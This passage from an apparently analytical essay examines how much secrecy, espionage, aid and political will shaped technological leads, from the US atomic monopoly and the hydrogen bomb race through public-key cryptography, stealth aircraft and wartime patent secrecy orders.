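The best argument for the monopoly's value is that it let the United States promise to defend Western Europe without keeping a large army there. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. The Soviet Union demobilised as well, but its remaining troops were much closer to Western Europe. Holloway says the bomb was a political and psychological counterweight to Soviet military power, and that it made Americans confident enough to take on commitments such as the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. Without the bomb, Congress would have had to pay for many more divisions or leave the Europeans to make their own arrangements with Moscow.

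The promise was worth more politically than militarily. Under Offtackle the Americans expected to lose most of the continent at the start of a war and retake it later. That plan would not have reassured the French. But European governments could rebuild their economies and keep their communist parties out of office without a guarantee of successful defence, as long as they believed that Stalin would not risk a war with the United States.

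Stalin may not have intended to start a war even if the Americans had had no bomb. His country was still recovering from the last war, and he was preparing for one decades away. If so, the bomb was deterring an attack that would not have come. But Western governments could not have known this, and they would have behaved differently if they had felt undefended.

The monopoly also had drawbacks. After Hiroshima, Stalin told Kurchatov that the balance of power "has been destroyed" and demanded a bomb as quickly as possible, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 1994 report. Kurchatov's assistant remembered that the scientists wanted to finish "before the American atom bomb fell on us". Holloway thinks the bomb made relations between the United States and the Soviet Union more hostile than they would have been without it.

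The monopoly was useful to the United States but not decisive. It allowed the United States to protect its allies cheaply for four years, and perhaps kept the Berlin crisis from turning into a war. It did not give the United States control over Soviet policy in Eastern Europe or stop the Soviet Union from catching up.

It is harder to say how much of this depended on the monopoly. Little changed at first when it ended. The Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until November 1, 1949, or for a third until December 28, when the United States had about 235 bombs. On September 24, less than a month after the Soviet test, the Soviet leadership told Kim Il Sung of North Korea not to attack the South. Stalin changed his mind in January 1950, but he told Kim this was because the communist victory in China had freed the Chinese to help. Holloway thinks that victory mattered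 more to the decision than the Soviet bomb, because Stalin cannot have thought that a handful of bombs had altered the balance very much.

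## 1950 to 1979: the hydrogen bomb and the later nuclear states

The Truman administration responded to the Soviet test by trying to build a far more powerful weapon. A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which requires temperatures so high that only a fission bomb can start it. When Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that the work would go ahead, nobody knew how to make one (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*).

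The physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found the method for building a hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1951. In their two-stage design, radiation from a fission bomb compressed a separate stage of fusion fuel. The United States tested the idea on November 1, 1952, with an 80-ton apparatus that no aircraft could carry, and began testing versions suitable for weapons on March 1, 1954. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb containing fusion fuel on August 12, 1953, and its first two-stage bomb on November 22, 1955.

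The American lead over the Soviet Union was about 49 months for the atomic bomb and 37 months for the two-stage hydrogen bomb. The design of the plutonium bomb had leaked before its first test. The lead was shorter for the two-stage bomb even though nobody has shown that a spy gave Moscow the method, probably because by 1950 the Soviet Union already had the reactors, weapons laboratory and experienced designers it had lacked in 1945.

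### Why the 1953 test counts differently

The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov called the 1953 device the layer cake because it was a single bomb with alternating layers of fission and fusion fuel. It was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. An American panel under Hans Bethe analysed the fallout and concluded that the device was a large fission bomb with some help from fusion. American experts have since mostly refused to call it a true hydrogen bomb.

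The Soviet layer cake's limited power is a better reason to rank it below the two-stage bomb than the small share of its energy that came from fusion. That share was only a fifth, but Wellerstein and Geist point out that it was the same in the American device of 1952. Designers could make a two-stage bomb almost as powerful as they liked, but by mid-1954 the Soviet team had found that a layer cake small enough to deliver could hardly exceed a megaton (a million tons of TNT) without very costly materials. The team built a handful of larger layer cakes, never tested them, and took them apart after the two-stage bomb worked.

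The definition also mattered in American politics. If the layer cake counts, the Soviet Union was only nine months behind, and it had a bomb that an aircraft could carry while the United States had only its 80-ton apparatus. That would have supported people who accused Oppenheimer of delaying the American programme, so his defenders had a reason to prefer the stricter definition. The stricter definition is nevertheless more useful for comparing countries, because every later hydrogen bomb programme ended with a two-stage design.

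### Fuchs's papers and an approach that failed

Klaus Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, five years before Teller and Ulam's discovery, so he could only pass on earlier ideas. Moscow received notes on a set of Los Alamos lectures by Enrico Fermi, probably through Fuchs, and in March 1948 Fuchs handed over a design that he and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked out two years earlier. Both relied on what physicists later called the Classical Super, in which a fission bomb would ignite one end of a long body of fusion fuel and the reaction would spread through the rest. American calculations had shown by 1950 that such a reaction cannot sustain itself. Soviet theorists worked on their version, which they called the Tube, until the end of 1953.

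Fuchs's 1948 papers did include one idea that later proved valuable, the use of radiation to compress fusion fuel. He and von Neumann had wanted it only to make the first ignition easier. Goncharov, who worked on the 1955 bomb and later had access to closed Russian archives, writes in *The Race Accelerates* that Soviet designers thought they could compress the fuel more simply with the shock of the explosion. They kept Fuchs's arrangement as a backup and never analysed it. Both sides therefore had part of the answer on paper for years without recognising it.

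In 1952, before they knew what Fuchs had given the Soviet Union, American physicists disagreed about how much his information would help it build a hydrogen bomb. Bethe told the Atomic Energy Commission that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". Teller feared that Fuchs had disclosed the use of radiation, and thought that the path from the early ideas to the right one was shorter than Bethe claimed. Holloway finds in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the Russian evidence supports Bethe, although Teller was right that Fuchs had disclosed the use of radiation, which Fuchs had denied to the FBI.

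The papers may have mattered more for what they led Soviet officials to do. Wellerstein (2013) traces them through the Soviet files in *The Spy, the Human Computer, and the H-bomb*. Within days of receiving a summary, Beria ordered Kurchatov and another senior official to evaluate the material. They used it to propose a full hydrogen bomb programme in 1948, more than a year before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. Wellerstein concludes that the papers saved little or no design time but persuaded Soviet leaders that the hydrogen bomb was worth the effort.

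Goncharov's account suggests that Truman's announcement was at least as important as the stolen papers. The papers led to Soviet orders in 1948 that brought in the group that included Sakharov, but these orders only told physicists to check whether such a bomb was feasible. The government held off on further decisions until Truman spoke. Its atomic committee met within four days of his statement, and on February 26, 1950 it ordered the development of both the layer cake and the Tube.

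Newspapers had also helped the Soviets a little. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, the London *Times* of October 19, 1945, reported a lecture in which the physicist Mark Oliphant said that a bomb 100 times as powerful as the first ones was possible.

### How Soviet physicists found the two-stage bomb

Sakharov had suggested in January 1949 that an atomic explosion might compress a layer cake better than ordinary explosives could, but he did not know how to arrange it. From 1952 his colleague Viktor Davidenko pressed the theorists to work on two-stage designs. On January 14, 1954, Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich sketched one in a memo to Yuli Khariton, the head of the laboratory. They expected hot gas from the first explosion to compress the second stage and overlooked the use of radiation.

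Six weeks later the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb in the Pacific. Soviet physicists could tell from its size that an effective method existed. They had just given up the Tube as hopeless, and they knew that a layer cake could not produce such an explosion. That left only some kind of two-stage bomb. Goncharov dates their discovery of compression by radiation to March and April 1954, three years after Teller and Ulam's.

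No Soviet document names an inventor. In a June 1955 report, Zeldovich and Sakharov wrote that several people had submitted some of the ideas independently and at the same time. This vagueness has encouraged other explanations.

One explanation is that Soviet scientists learned the method from fallout. The American writers Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in 1990 that they could have done so by analysing debris from the 1952 test. Khariton and two colleagues discussed this article in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996). The Soviet effort to collect that debris seems to have been feeble. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and Davidenko gathered fresh snow in the hope of finding traces, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down a drain. The memo of January 1954 is stronger evidence against this explanation, because it still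 lacked the central idea fourteen months after the test. Soviet scientists did study fallout from the American tests of 1954 to find out what materials the bombs contained. Some of those results may have come in time to help, so fallout could have played a small part.

Other writers, including Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman in *The Nuclear Express*, suspect an undiscovered spy. Historians called their case sketchy but worth investigating, according to Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008). Secrets could also have leaked in January 1953, when the physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret document about the hydrogen bomb on a train, as the American Institute of Physics' *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared* describes. But Soviet designers were working on the wrong kind of compression a year later, so they probably never received the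 document.

Wellerstein and Geist add two arguments against theft. After designing their own two-stage bomb, Soviet scientists were still unsure whether American bombs worked the same way. And Sakharov later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, so the security services would have gained a great deal by revealing that he had copied his greatest achievement, but they never did. Independent discovery is by far the most likely explanation, although the Americans had shown, by exploding their bombs, that there was something to discover.

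### The first five nuclear states

Five countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1968. The table counts only two-stage bombs that worked roughly as intended.

| State | First fission test | First true fusion test | Time between | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 3 months | British and refugee scientists during the war |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | Spies for the fission bomb, German uranium and specialists |
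| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | A British tip in 1967 |
| China | October 1964 | December 1966 | 2 years 2 months | Soviet aid until 1959 |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, Billaud and Journé (2008) count the Soviet "layer cake" design and a British test of May 1957, so both countries take less than five years to get from their first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb. They date China's success to its first full-size bomb in June 1967, while Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, dates it to a smaller test of the same principle six months earlier.

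**Britain** took longer than the Soviet Union to get from decision to test, which suggests that knowing the design was not what mattered most. About 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and one of them, William Penney, led the British project after the law of 1946 cut off American information. Attlee's government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one five years and nine months later. The Soviet Union, with stolen papers instead of experienced staff, had needed four years from its decision to start a crash programme. Much of the British delay came from building the plants. The first plutonium reactor, at Windscale in north-west England, did not start until October 1950.

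British scientists had left the American bomb project before 1951, so they had no finished hydrogen bomb design to draw on. Britain decided to develop its own in July 1954. In May 1957 it invited reporters to watch tests in the central Pacific, and newspapers announced that Britain had become a thermonuclear power. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, disputes those reports. The first two-stage bomb produced much less than the intended megaton, and the most powerful of the early tests was a very large fission bomb. Britain's two-stage bomb reached a megaton that November. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States and Britain could share weapon designs again, partly because Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb without American help.

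**France** had some of the pioneers of fission research, including several who had spent the war on the British reactor project in Canada. Its governments changed often and were fighting colonial wars, and most French scientists opposed a bomb. In 1954, an office with five employees began preparing a test.

After France's first atomic test in 1960, its physicists expected to move on to the hydrogen bomb. They knew that such bombs worked and what fuel they used, and they had powerful American computers and a rough idea of the size and weight of American weapons based in Europe. But the defence ministry refused to pay for the research. It wanted fission warheads for its bombers and submarines first, and the war in Algeria was expensive. In 1966 de Gaulle began to insist on results by 1968, and his minister for research pressed the laboratories hard.

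The physicist Michel Carayol found the right design for the French hydrogen bomb in April 1967, but his colleagues were not impressed. Pierre Billaud, who had run the design centre and co-wrote the account, admits that he disliked the idea and greatly regrets having done so. In September the laboratory scheduled Carayol's design for testing alongside two rival ones. Two weeks later the French military attaché in London passed on a brief technical message from Sir William Cook, who had led the British hydrogen bomb work. The message allowed the French to recognise that Carayol's design was correct, and they redirected the programme within two days. They still prepared another device in case the British had misled them.

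Cook's message would have been little use to a laboratory that had not already thought of the answer. Billaud and Journé think he almost certainly acted with official approval, in the hope that de Gaulle would let Britain join the European Common Market. De Gaulle blocked British entry again that November. Billaud had colleagues to defend and rivals to criticise, but he also blames himself for missing the solution, which makes his account of it more credible.

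**China** began its programme in 1955 and received a great deal of Soviet help. In an agreement of October 1957, Moscow promised a model atomic bomb and technical documents. In June 1959 it told China in writing that it would not send them, and the Chinese later named their first bomb "596" after that month. By then the Soviet Union had helped design many of China's nuclear plants, including the one that enriched uranium for the 1964 test. That help probably saved China more time than the model bomb would have.

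Soviet help with the hydrogen bomb was less useful. Chinese designers started from an incomplete version of the layer cake, spent about a year on it, and decided that it could not become a true hydrogen bomb. They later returned to it because they had nothing better. They also tried a design close to the Classical Super. Zhang mentions accounts that Fuchs, who had moved to East Germany after leaving a British prison, met a senior Chinese physicist in July 1959. If the idea for that design came from this meeting, Fuchs had led a second country to try the same unworkable approach.

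The Chinese also searched the foreign press. They borrowed every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library, but the only useful thing they found was a sentence that mentioned Teller's "brilliant idea" without describing it. American secrecy had kept the method out of these newspapers for 14 years, but the Chinese designers found it for themselves in 1965.

### Spying, aid, money or political will

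None of the usual explanations fits all five countries. If secret knowledge of the design had set the pace, Britain would have built an atomic bomb faster than the Soviet Union. Aid does not explain why China moved so quickly after it lost Soviet help. Money explains a good deal about the fission bomb, which required large plants, but France was much richer per person than China and took almost four times as long to get from fission to fusion.

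Political will fits better. The time between two tests includes years when a government was not seriously trying, so it helps to count from a firm government order instead:

- The United States took 33 months from Truman's announcement.
- The Soviet Union took 69 months from its order of February 1950.
- Britain took 40 months from its decision of July 1954.
- France took between two and three years from the pressure that began in 1966.
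- China took 23 months from February 1965, when its leaders approved a target date of 1968.

France and China look much alike on this measure, which largely resolves the puzzle of the slow French programme. Mao had complained that three years was too slow. In 1967 the Chinese brought their full-size test forward because they expected a French one that year, and "being ahead of France" became a slogan in the laboratory.

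Ord finds the same pattern in the wartime programmes. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before its government fully committed to it, and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

But will is also the easiest explanation to infer from the result, because any government that succeeded quickly can be assumed to have wanted the bomb badly. Using the dates of written orders reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since cautious governments may wait until their scientists are confident. China, for example, had kept a separate group of theorists working on fusion since December 1960, and its hydrogen bomb took six years counted from then. The later countries also knew from the start that a powerful two-stage bomb, or something like it, was possible.

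Five cases are too few to separate these causes. Five countries can finish in 120 different orders, and 5 of those either match the real order or differ from it only by swapping two consecutive countries. A factor that had nothing to do with speed would therefore fit that well one time in 24. A historian who tried ten such factors, each independent of the others, would have about a one-in-three chance of finding at least one that did. The cases also influenced one another, because later governments learned something from every test. And a list of successes leaves out countries such as Sweden, which had good physicists and worked on a bomb but gave it up in the 1960s.

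The comparison still shows that having the design was not enough for a country to move quickly, and that these countries caught up without it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, tried to measure the value of design secrecy directly by testing whether a few able physicists with no weapons experience could design an atomic bomb from public sources. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the work from May 1964 to April 1967. American analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever state might get the bomb next.

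The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon that would significantly affect a small country's foreign relations. They could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid all classified information. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. The National Security Archive (2025) published the surviving records, from which officials have removed almost all the technical content, including the reading list.

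The physicists thought they could have finished the simpler gun design much sooner, but they chose implosion as a more challenging and appealing problem. Two reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of work.

The laboratory held a "hypothetical test" on paper instead of setting off an explosion. Its experts judged that the weapon would have worked. Dobson remembered one of them, James Frank, saying that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The design was too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

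This is good evidence that by the mid-1960s secrecy no longer kept a competent team from designing a fission bomb. It is weaker evidence about the 1940s, because the three men knew that a bomb was possible and could read 20 years of published work on explosives, reactors and nuclear physics. The general idea of implosion had also been public since the Rosenberg trial of 1951. The roughly 20 months they took to reach a first design therefore do not show how long Khariton's group would have needed without Fuchs.

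Frank said that the three physicists ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he doubted that just any three could have done the same work. He also warned that understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints. Machinists could supposedly have built the device from the team's report, but nobody tried, so the experiment did not test the tacit knowledge that manufacturing would have required.

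Above all, it left out the work of obtaining fissile material. The team assumed that its imaginary country already had plutonium, factories and a place to test explosives. An appendix called plutonium "the major expense" and estimated $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, plus $10 million a year to run them with several hundred staff, whereas three people had done the design part-time.

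The physicists considered their fission design credible without a nuclear test, but saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". The need for testing was thus a barrier in addition to secrecy, because a country that worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb would still need a nuclear test to be sure its design worked.

### The Progressive case

Twelve years later Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, set out to find the principle of the hydrogen bomb for himself. He read public articles, toured weapons plants with official permission and interviewed people who worked in the field, so he could ask the kind of questions that Livermore had forbidden its three physicists to ask. He believed that secrecy mainly kept citizens out of the debate over nuclear weapons, and he wrote an article about the bomb for *The Progressive*, a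 small political magazine in Wisconsin.

In March 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine from printing the article. It argued that the article contained Restricted Data, even if a private citizen had worked the data out from public sources. The editors replied that the information was already available and that the First Amendment protected them.

In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He accepted that the article was probably not a recipe for a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping publication would deprive the magazine of a right for a time, while wrongly allowing it might lead to deaths in a nuclear war. This reasoning gives even a tiny chance of disaster enormous weight, so a court could use it to suppress almost anything about nuclear weapons.

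The secret lasted six more months. In May a researcher found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Other people began working out the principle too, helped by the publicity. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a long letter on the subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. A month later Morland printed a correction because he had got part of the mechanism wrong.

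The government showed every reader that Morland was close to the truth when it sued. The censors of the *Smyth Report* had made a similar mistake when they cut a sentence that was already in print. Officials could not explain what was dangerous in Morland's article without confirming it. If they had ignored the article, foreign experts would have had to decide for themselves whether an amateur's account was reliable.

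Morland had help from interviews, plant tours and nearly three decades of scattered publications, and he knew that the answer existed, so his case is poor evidence that anyone can reason out a secret from nothing. But the same was true of any foreign government with a few good physicists. As far as anyone knows, no country has used his article to build a hydrogen bomb, and any country that tried would have needed a working fission bomb first.

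## 1960s to 2020s: other sciences, secret and open, and the price of secrecy

Every country that built nuclear weapons had to build industrial plants as well as learn secrets, so it is hard to tell how much of any lead came from keeping the science secret. Two later technologies make this easier to judge. Public-key cryptography was almost pure mathematics, and the British government kept it secret. Stealth aircraft are extremely hard to build, but a Soviet physicist had published the theory behind them.

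### Public-key cryptography

With an ordinary cipher, the sender and receiver need the same secret key, which has to reach both of them safely. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was looking for a way to save the cost of delivering keys. According to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998), a wartime idea from Bell Telephone Laboratories inspired him. The receiver of a call could add noise to the line, so that an eavesdropper heard little else. The receiver could then remove the noise, having made it, so the caller needed no key.

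Ellis wrote two internal papers in 1970 on doing something similar with other kinds of signal, which GCHQ released in 2016, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. He had no practical method, but in 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found one. It was a variant of the system now called RSA, in which the receiver multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product *n*, along with another number *e*. To send a message *m*, written as a number, the sender calculates

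*c = mᵉ mod n*

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The receiver recovers the message by calculating *cᵈ mod n*, where *d* is a private number that is easy to find only for someone who knows the two primes. With the primes 3 and 11, for example, *n* is 33, and *e* and *d* can be 3 and 7. The message 4 becomes 64, which leaves a remainder of 31, and 31 to the seventh power leaves a remainder of 4 again. Anyone can split 33 into its primes, but an ordinary computer would take far too long to split a number hundreds of digits long.

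Academics soon made the same discoveries and published them. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described the general idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found RSA in 1977. GCHQ was therefore about six years ahead on the idea and four years ahead on Cocks's method.

GCHQ seems to have done nothing with this lead. Cocks says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency thought seriously about using his method and decided, "quite correctly at the time", that it was too expensive. Schneier thinks GCHQ never understood how significant the discovery was. Both may be right, since the method became most valuable when strangers began to communicate over the internet, which nobody at GCHQ needed to do in 1973. Ellis told Diffie when they met in 1982 that "you did more with it than we did", according to The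 Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*. GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died.

GCHQ also intercepts other countries' messages, so it could have gained something by delaying strong encryption abroad. The American National Security Agency tried to restrict the technology after Diffie's discovery. But if the method was too expensive for GCHQ in 1973, most foreign governments could not have afforded it either. The secret discovery was not enough to give GCHQ an advantage, because GCHQ had no use for it yet.

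### Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft reflects so little radar energy that defenders detect it late or not at all. To design one, engineers must predict how radar waves scatter from its surfaces and edges. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev developed a way to calculate the scattering from edges and published it in Moscow. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) dates the publication to 1962, while The Moscow Times' *Soviet Scientist Unlocked the Secret of Stealth* gives 1966. Ben Rich, who ran the secret Skunk Works laboratory of the American company Lockheed, admitted in his memoirs that the key idea for its stealth aircraft came from Ufimtsev's paper. Northrop used the same theory for the B-2 bomber.

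*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) describes what Lockheed had to add to the theory to build its first stealth aircraft, the F-117. The shape that reflected the least radar was so unsuited to flight that engineers called it the "Hopeless Diamond", and Lockheed's most famous designer thought it would never fly. It flew because software that drew on more than 20 years of work constantly adjusted the controls. The workmanship also had to be nearly perfect, because three loose screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface could make the aircraft visible to radar.

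The F-117 entered service in 1983, and China did not commission a stealth fighter until the J-20 in 2017. By then American professors had published more of the technical ideas, and Russian and Chinese engineers had examined the wreck of an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. The United States therefore held a long lead without keeping the basic science secret.

But the United States kept the engineering secret, and the Air Force did not admit until 1988 that the F-117 existed. So the history of stealth does not show that Lockheed could have published its drawings without losing anything.

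| Technology | Basic science | What else a rival needed | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Partly public before the war | Fissile material and the plants to make it | 4 years over the Soviet Union |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | Secret | A fission bomb, fissile material and tests | 3 years over the Soviet Union |
| Public-key cryptography | Secret | Computers | 4 to 6 years over academics |
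| Stealth aircraft | Published | Software, materials and very precise manufacturing | 34 years over China |

Stealth, whose basic science was public, has the longest lead in the table, at 34 years. Four cases cannot establish a rule, and China was a poor country with an outdated aircraft industry for much of that time. But if secret science were the main source of long leads, stealth should have spread fastest.

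### Skill that documents do not carry

In 1945 Groves argued that the need for industrial know-how would delay a rival more than the physics would. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made a similar argument about designing the bomb itself. They combined the history of how nuclear weapons spread with interviews with designers about their work to find out how much of the skill was tacit.

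The Manhattan Project's physicists had expected the bomb to be easy to design. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the design work would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

The two sociologists concluded that nuclear weapons could, in a limited sense, be uninvented. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would disappear, and anyone who wanted the weapons later would have to reinvent part of the work even if they had the old documents. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the loss of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament harder to reverse.

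Interviews with weapons designers are useful evidence of how they work, but the designers probably overstated how irreplaceable they were. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and people at the weapons laboratories had an incentive to say that their skills would vanish without continued work.

A better example is Fogbank, the codename of a material that the United States made in the 1980s. When officials wanted to refurbish Navy warheads in the 1990s and again in 2005, they could not reproduce it. The government had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. According to Gilli and Gilli, recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down, so Fogbank is also an example of bad record-keeping.

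How much tacit knowledge a country needs depends on what it wants to build. The three inexperienced physicists in the Nth Country Experiment produced a credible fission design on paper, although nobody tried to build it. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) lists a test site and institutions able to manage a large construction project among the requirements, along with fissile material and plants. A government that has all of these can probably let its designers learn from their mistakes if it wants only a simple bomb, but they would have much more to learn to build a compact hydrogen bomb.

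### Why stolen designs did not give China an equal fighter

The Soviet Union copied the Nagasaki bomb from stolen papers in four years. The political scientists Gilli and Gilli think modern weapons are much harder to copy. They compare Germany's attempt to match the British battleship *Dreadnought*, which entered service in 1906, with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, which entered service in 2005.

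They chose these cases because copying should have been easier for China than for Germany if it depended on money and information. China's economy grew by about 3,000% between 1991 and 2017, compared with 88% for Germany between 1890 and 1916. China's military spending rose tenfold, from $23 billion to $228 billion, while Germany's only doubled. Hackers also took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers between 2007 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. Germany had much less access to British technology and neglected some of what it did have.

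Germany nevertheless caught up within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, both fleets hit with a little over 2% of their shells. China began work on its J-20 fighter in the late 1990s and had a finished aircraft only in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged in 2019 that the J-20 was still inferior to the F-22. Its shape made it easier to detect from the sides and rear. China had spent about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 was still not ready, and one had exploded in a ground test.

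Their explanation begins with the number of parts in a combat aircraft, which rose from hundreds in the 1930s to about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two parts might interfere with each other, and *k* parts make *k(k − 1)/2* pairs, or about 125,000 pairs for 500 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers find out which ones do mainly by building and testing. That knowledge is spread across large organisations, so even a defector could bring only a small part of it. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, while more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35.

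Gilli and Gilli also argue that copying saved China little money. They put the J-20 at $100 million to $120 million per aircraft and the F-22 at $143 million, and call this a saving of 14 to 20%, but those prices give a saving of 16 to 30%. The price per aircraft is also a poor measure, because stolen designs would mainly reduce the cost of research and development. The time taken is a better measure, and it was about 20 years for both aircraft.

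Robert Farley, who writes on military technology, objects to the choice of the *Dreadnought*. In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), he points out that its builders mostly recombined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Japan and the United States had thought of a battleship with only big guns before Britain did, but built theirs more slowly. Farley thinks precision-guided weapons are a better modern comparison, and China has copied those more successfully than stealth. He also says that Gilli and Gilli leave out legal barriers such as export controls.

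This is a serious objection, because the difference between the two cases may come from how new the technology was rather than from the century. Germany also started from a stronger position than China. Its Krupp steelworks already made better armour than British firms did, while China's aircraft factories had experience only with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s.

Gilli and Gilli had quoted Michael Horowitz as saying that specific technologies are not hard to copy. He was one of two scholars who responded to them in *Correspondence* (2019), an exchange in the same journal.

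Some of the evidence about the J-20 is also thin. Gilli and Gilli judged its electronics largely from China's trouble with engines and flight software. The aircraft has improved since their 2019 article, which listed the ability to steer with engine thrust among its missing features. Sandboxx's *Stolen stealth fighter* reports that the latest versions can do this. A commentary on 19FortyFive, another military website, still expresses doubt that China can match everything inside an American stealth fighter.

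Even if the J-20 is as bad as its critics think, the theft may still have helped. Nobody knows how long China would have taken without the stolen data, and it may have needed 30 years instead of 20. The comparison supports the conclusion that China still had to build an industry and do its own testing. As with the Soviet bomb, the value of the stolen designs depended on what the country could already do.

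### What secrecy orders cost American inventors

Secrecy also has disadvantages for the side that imposes it, and the Second World War offers an unusual chance to measure them. In July 1940 Congress allowed the Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret and to withhold their patents for as long as necessary. The office issued about 11,200 such orders, covering roughly one application in 25. In November 1945 it cancelled almost all of them at once.

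In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, the economist Gross (2022) matched archival lists of these orders to nearly 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. Without the Manhattan Project, whose patents mostly stayed secret after 1945, he had 8,475 secret applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He compared them with other patents from the same field and year, and separately looked at 13,131 that officials had reviewed for secrecy but left open. This second group helps rule out the review itself, or the military interest behind it, as the cause of the effects.

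Gross took firms that had received at least one secrecy order and compared their patenting before and after the war. The table shows how much less likely a firm was to file any patent in a field if all its wartime applications in that field had been secret than if almost none had. The effect would be half as large for a firm with half its applications under secrecy.

| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
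|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 points | −30 points | −25 points |
| Without government research contracts | −40 points | −38 points | −26 points |
| With fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 points | −65 points | −40 points |

Secrecy orders had no clear effect on firms that held contracts with the government's main wartime research office. These firms had a customer for secret inventions and could get permission to show them to suppliers. An order could make years of research worthless for small firms without a government customer, and many of them moved to other fields or stopped patenting.

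Gross also looked at whether later inventors built on the secret inventions. An application filed in 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, while one from 1945 became public within months. Among firms without research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after he allowed for the normal difference between the two years. He found no such difference for contractors or for all patents together. The gap was largest in citations from inventions three to four years later and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed follow-up work rather than permanently prevented it.

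Secret inventions also stayed off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The orders do seem to have kept information out of print. Gross traced 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Words from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. This is good evidence about publication, but it does not cover spies, who could obtain information before it was published.

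Firms that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, although Gross thinks the large effect on small firms points to less research. He cannot say whether the country as a whole invented less, because the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war.

The evidence that compartmentalisation slows work is much weaker and comes from individual cases, such as the early American delays that Quist blamed on secrecy and Bothe's uncorrected graphite measurement. GCHQ may be another case. Its few cleared mathematicians took three years to get from Ellis's idea to Cocks's method, while academics needed about a year after Diffie and Hellman published. But Diffie and Hellman told their readers more than Ellis had told his colleagues, so openness may not explain the whole difference. Groves, by contrast, thought compartmentalisation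 saved time.

### Weighing the cost against the delay

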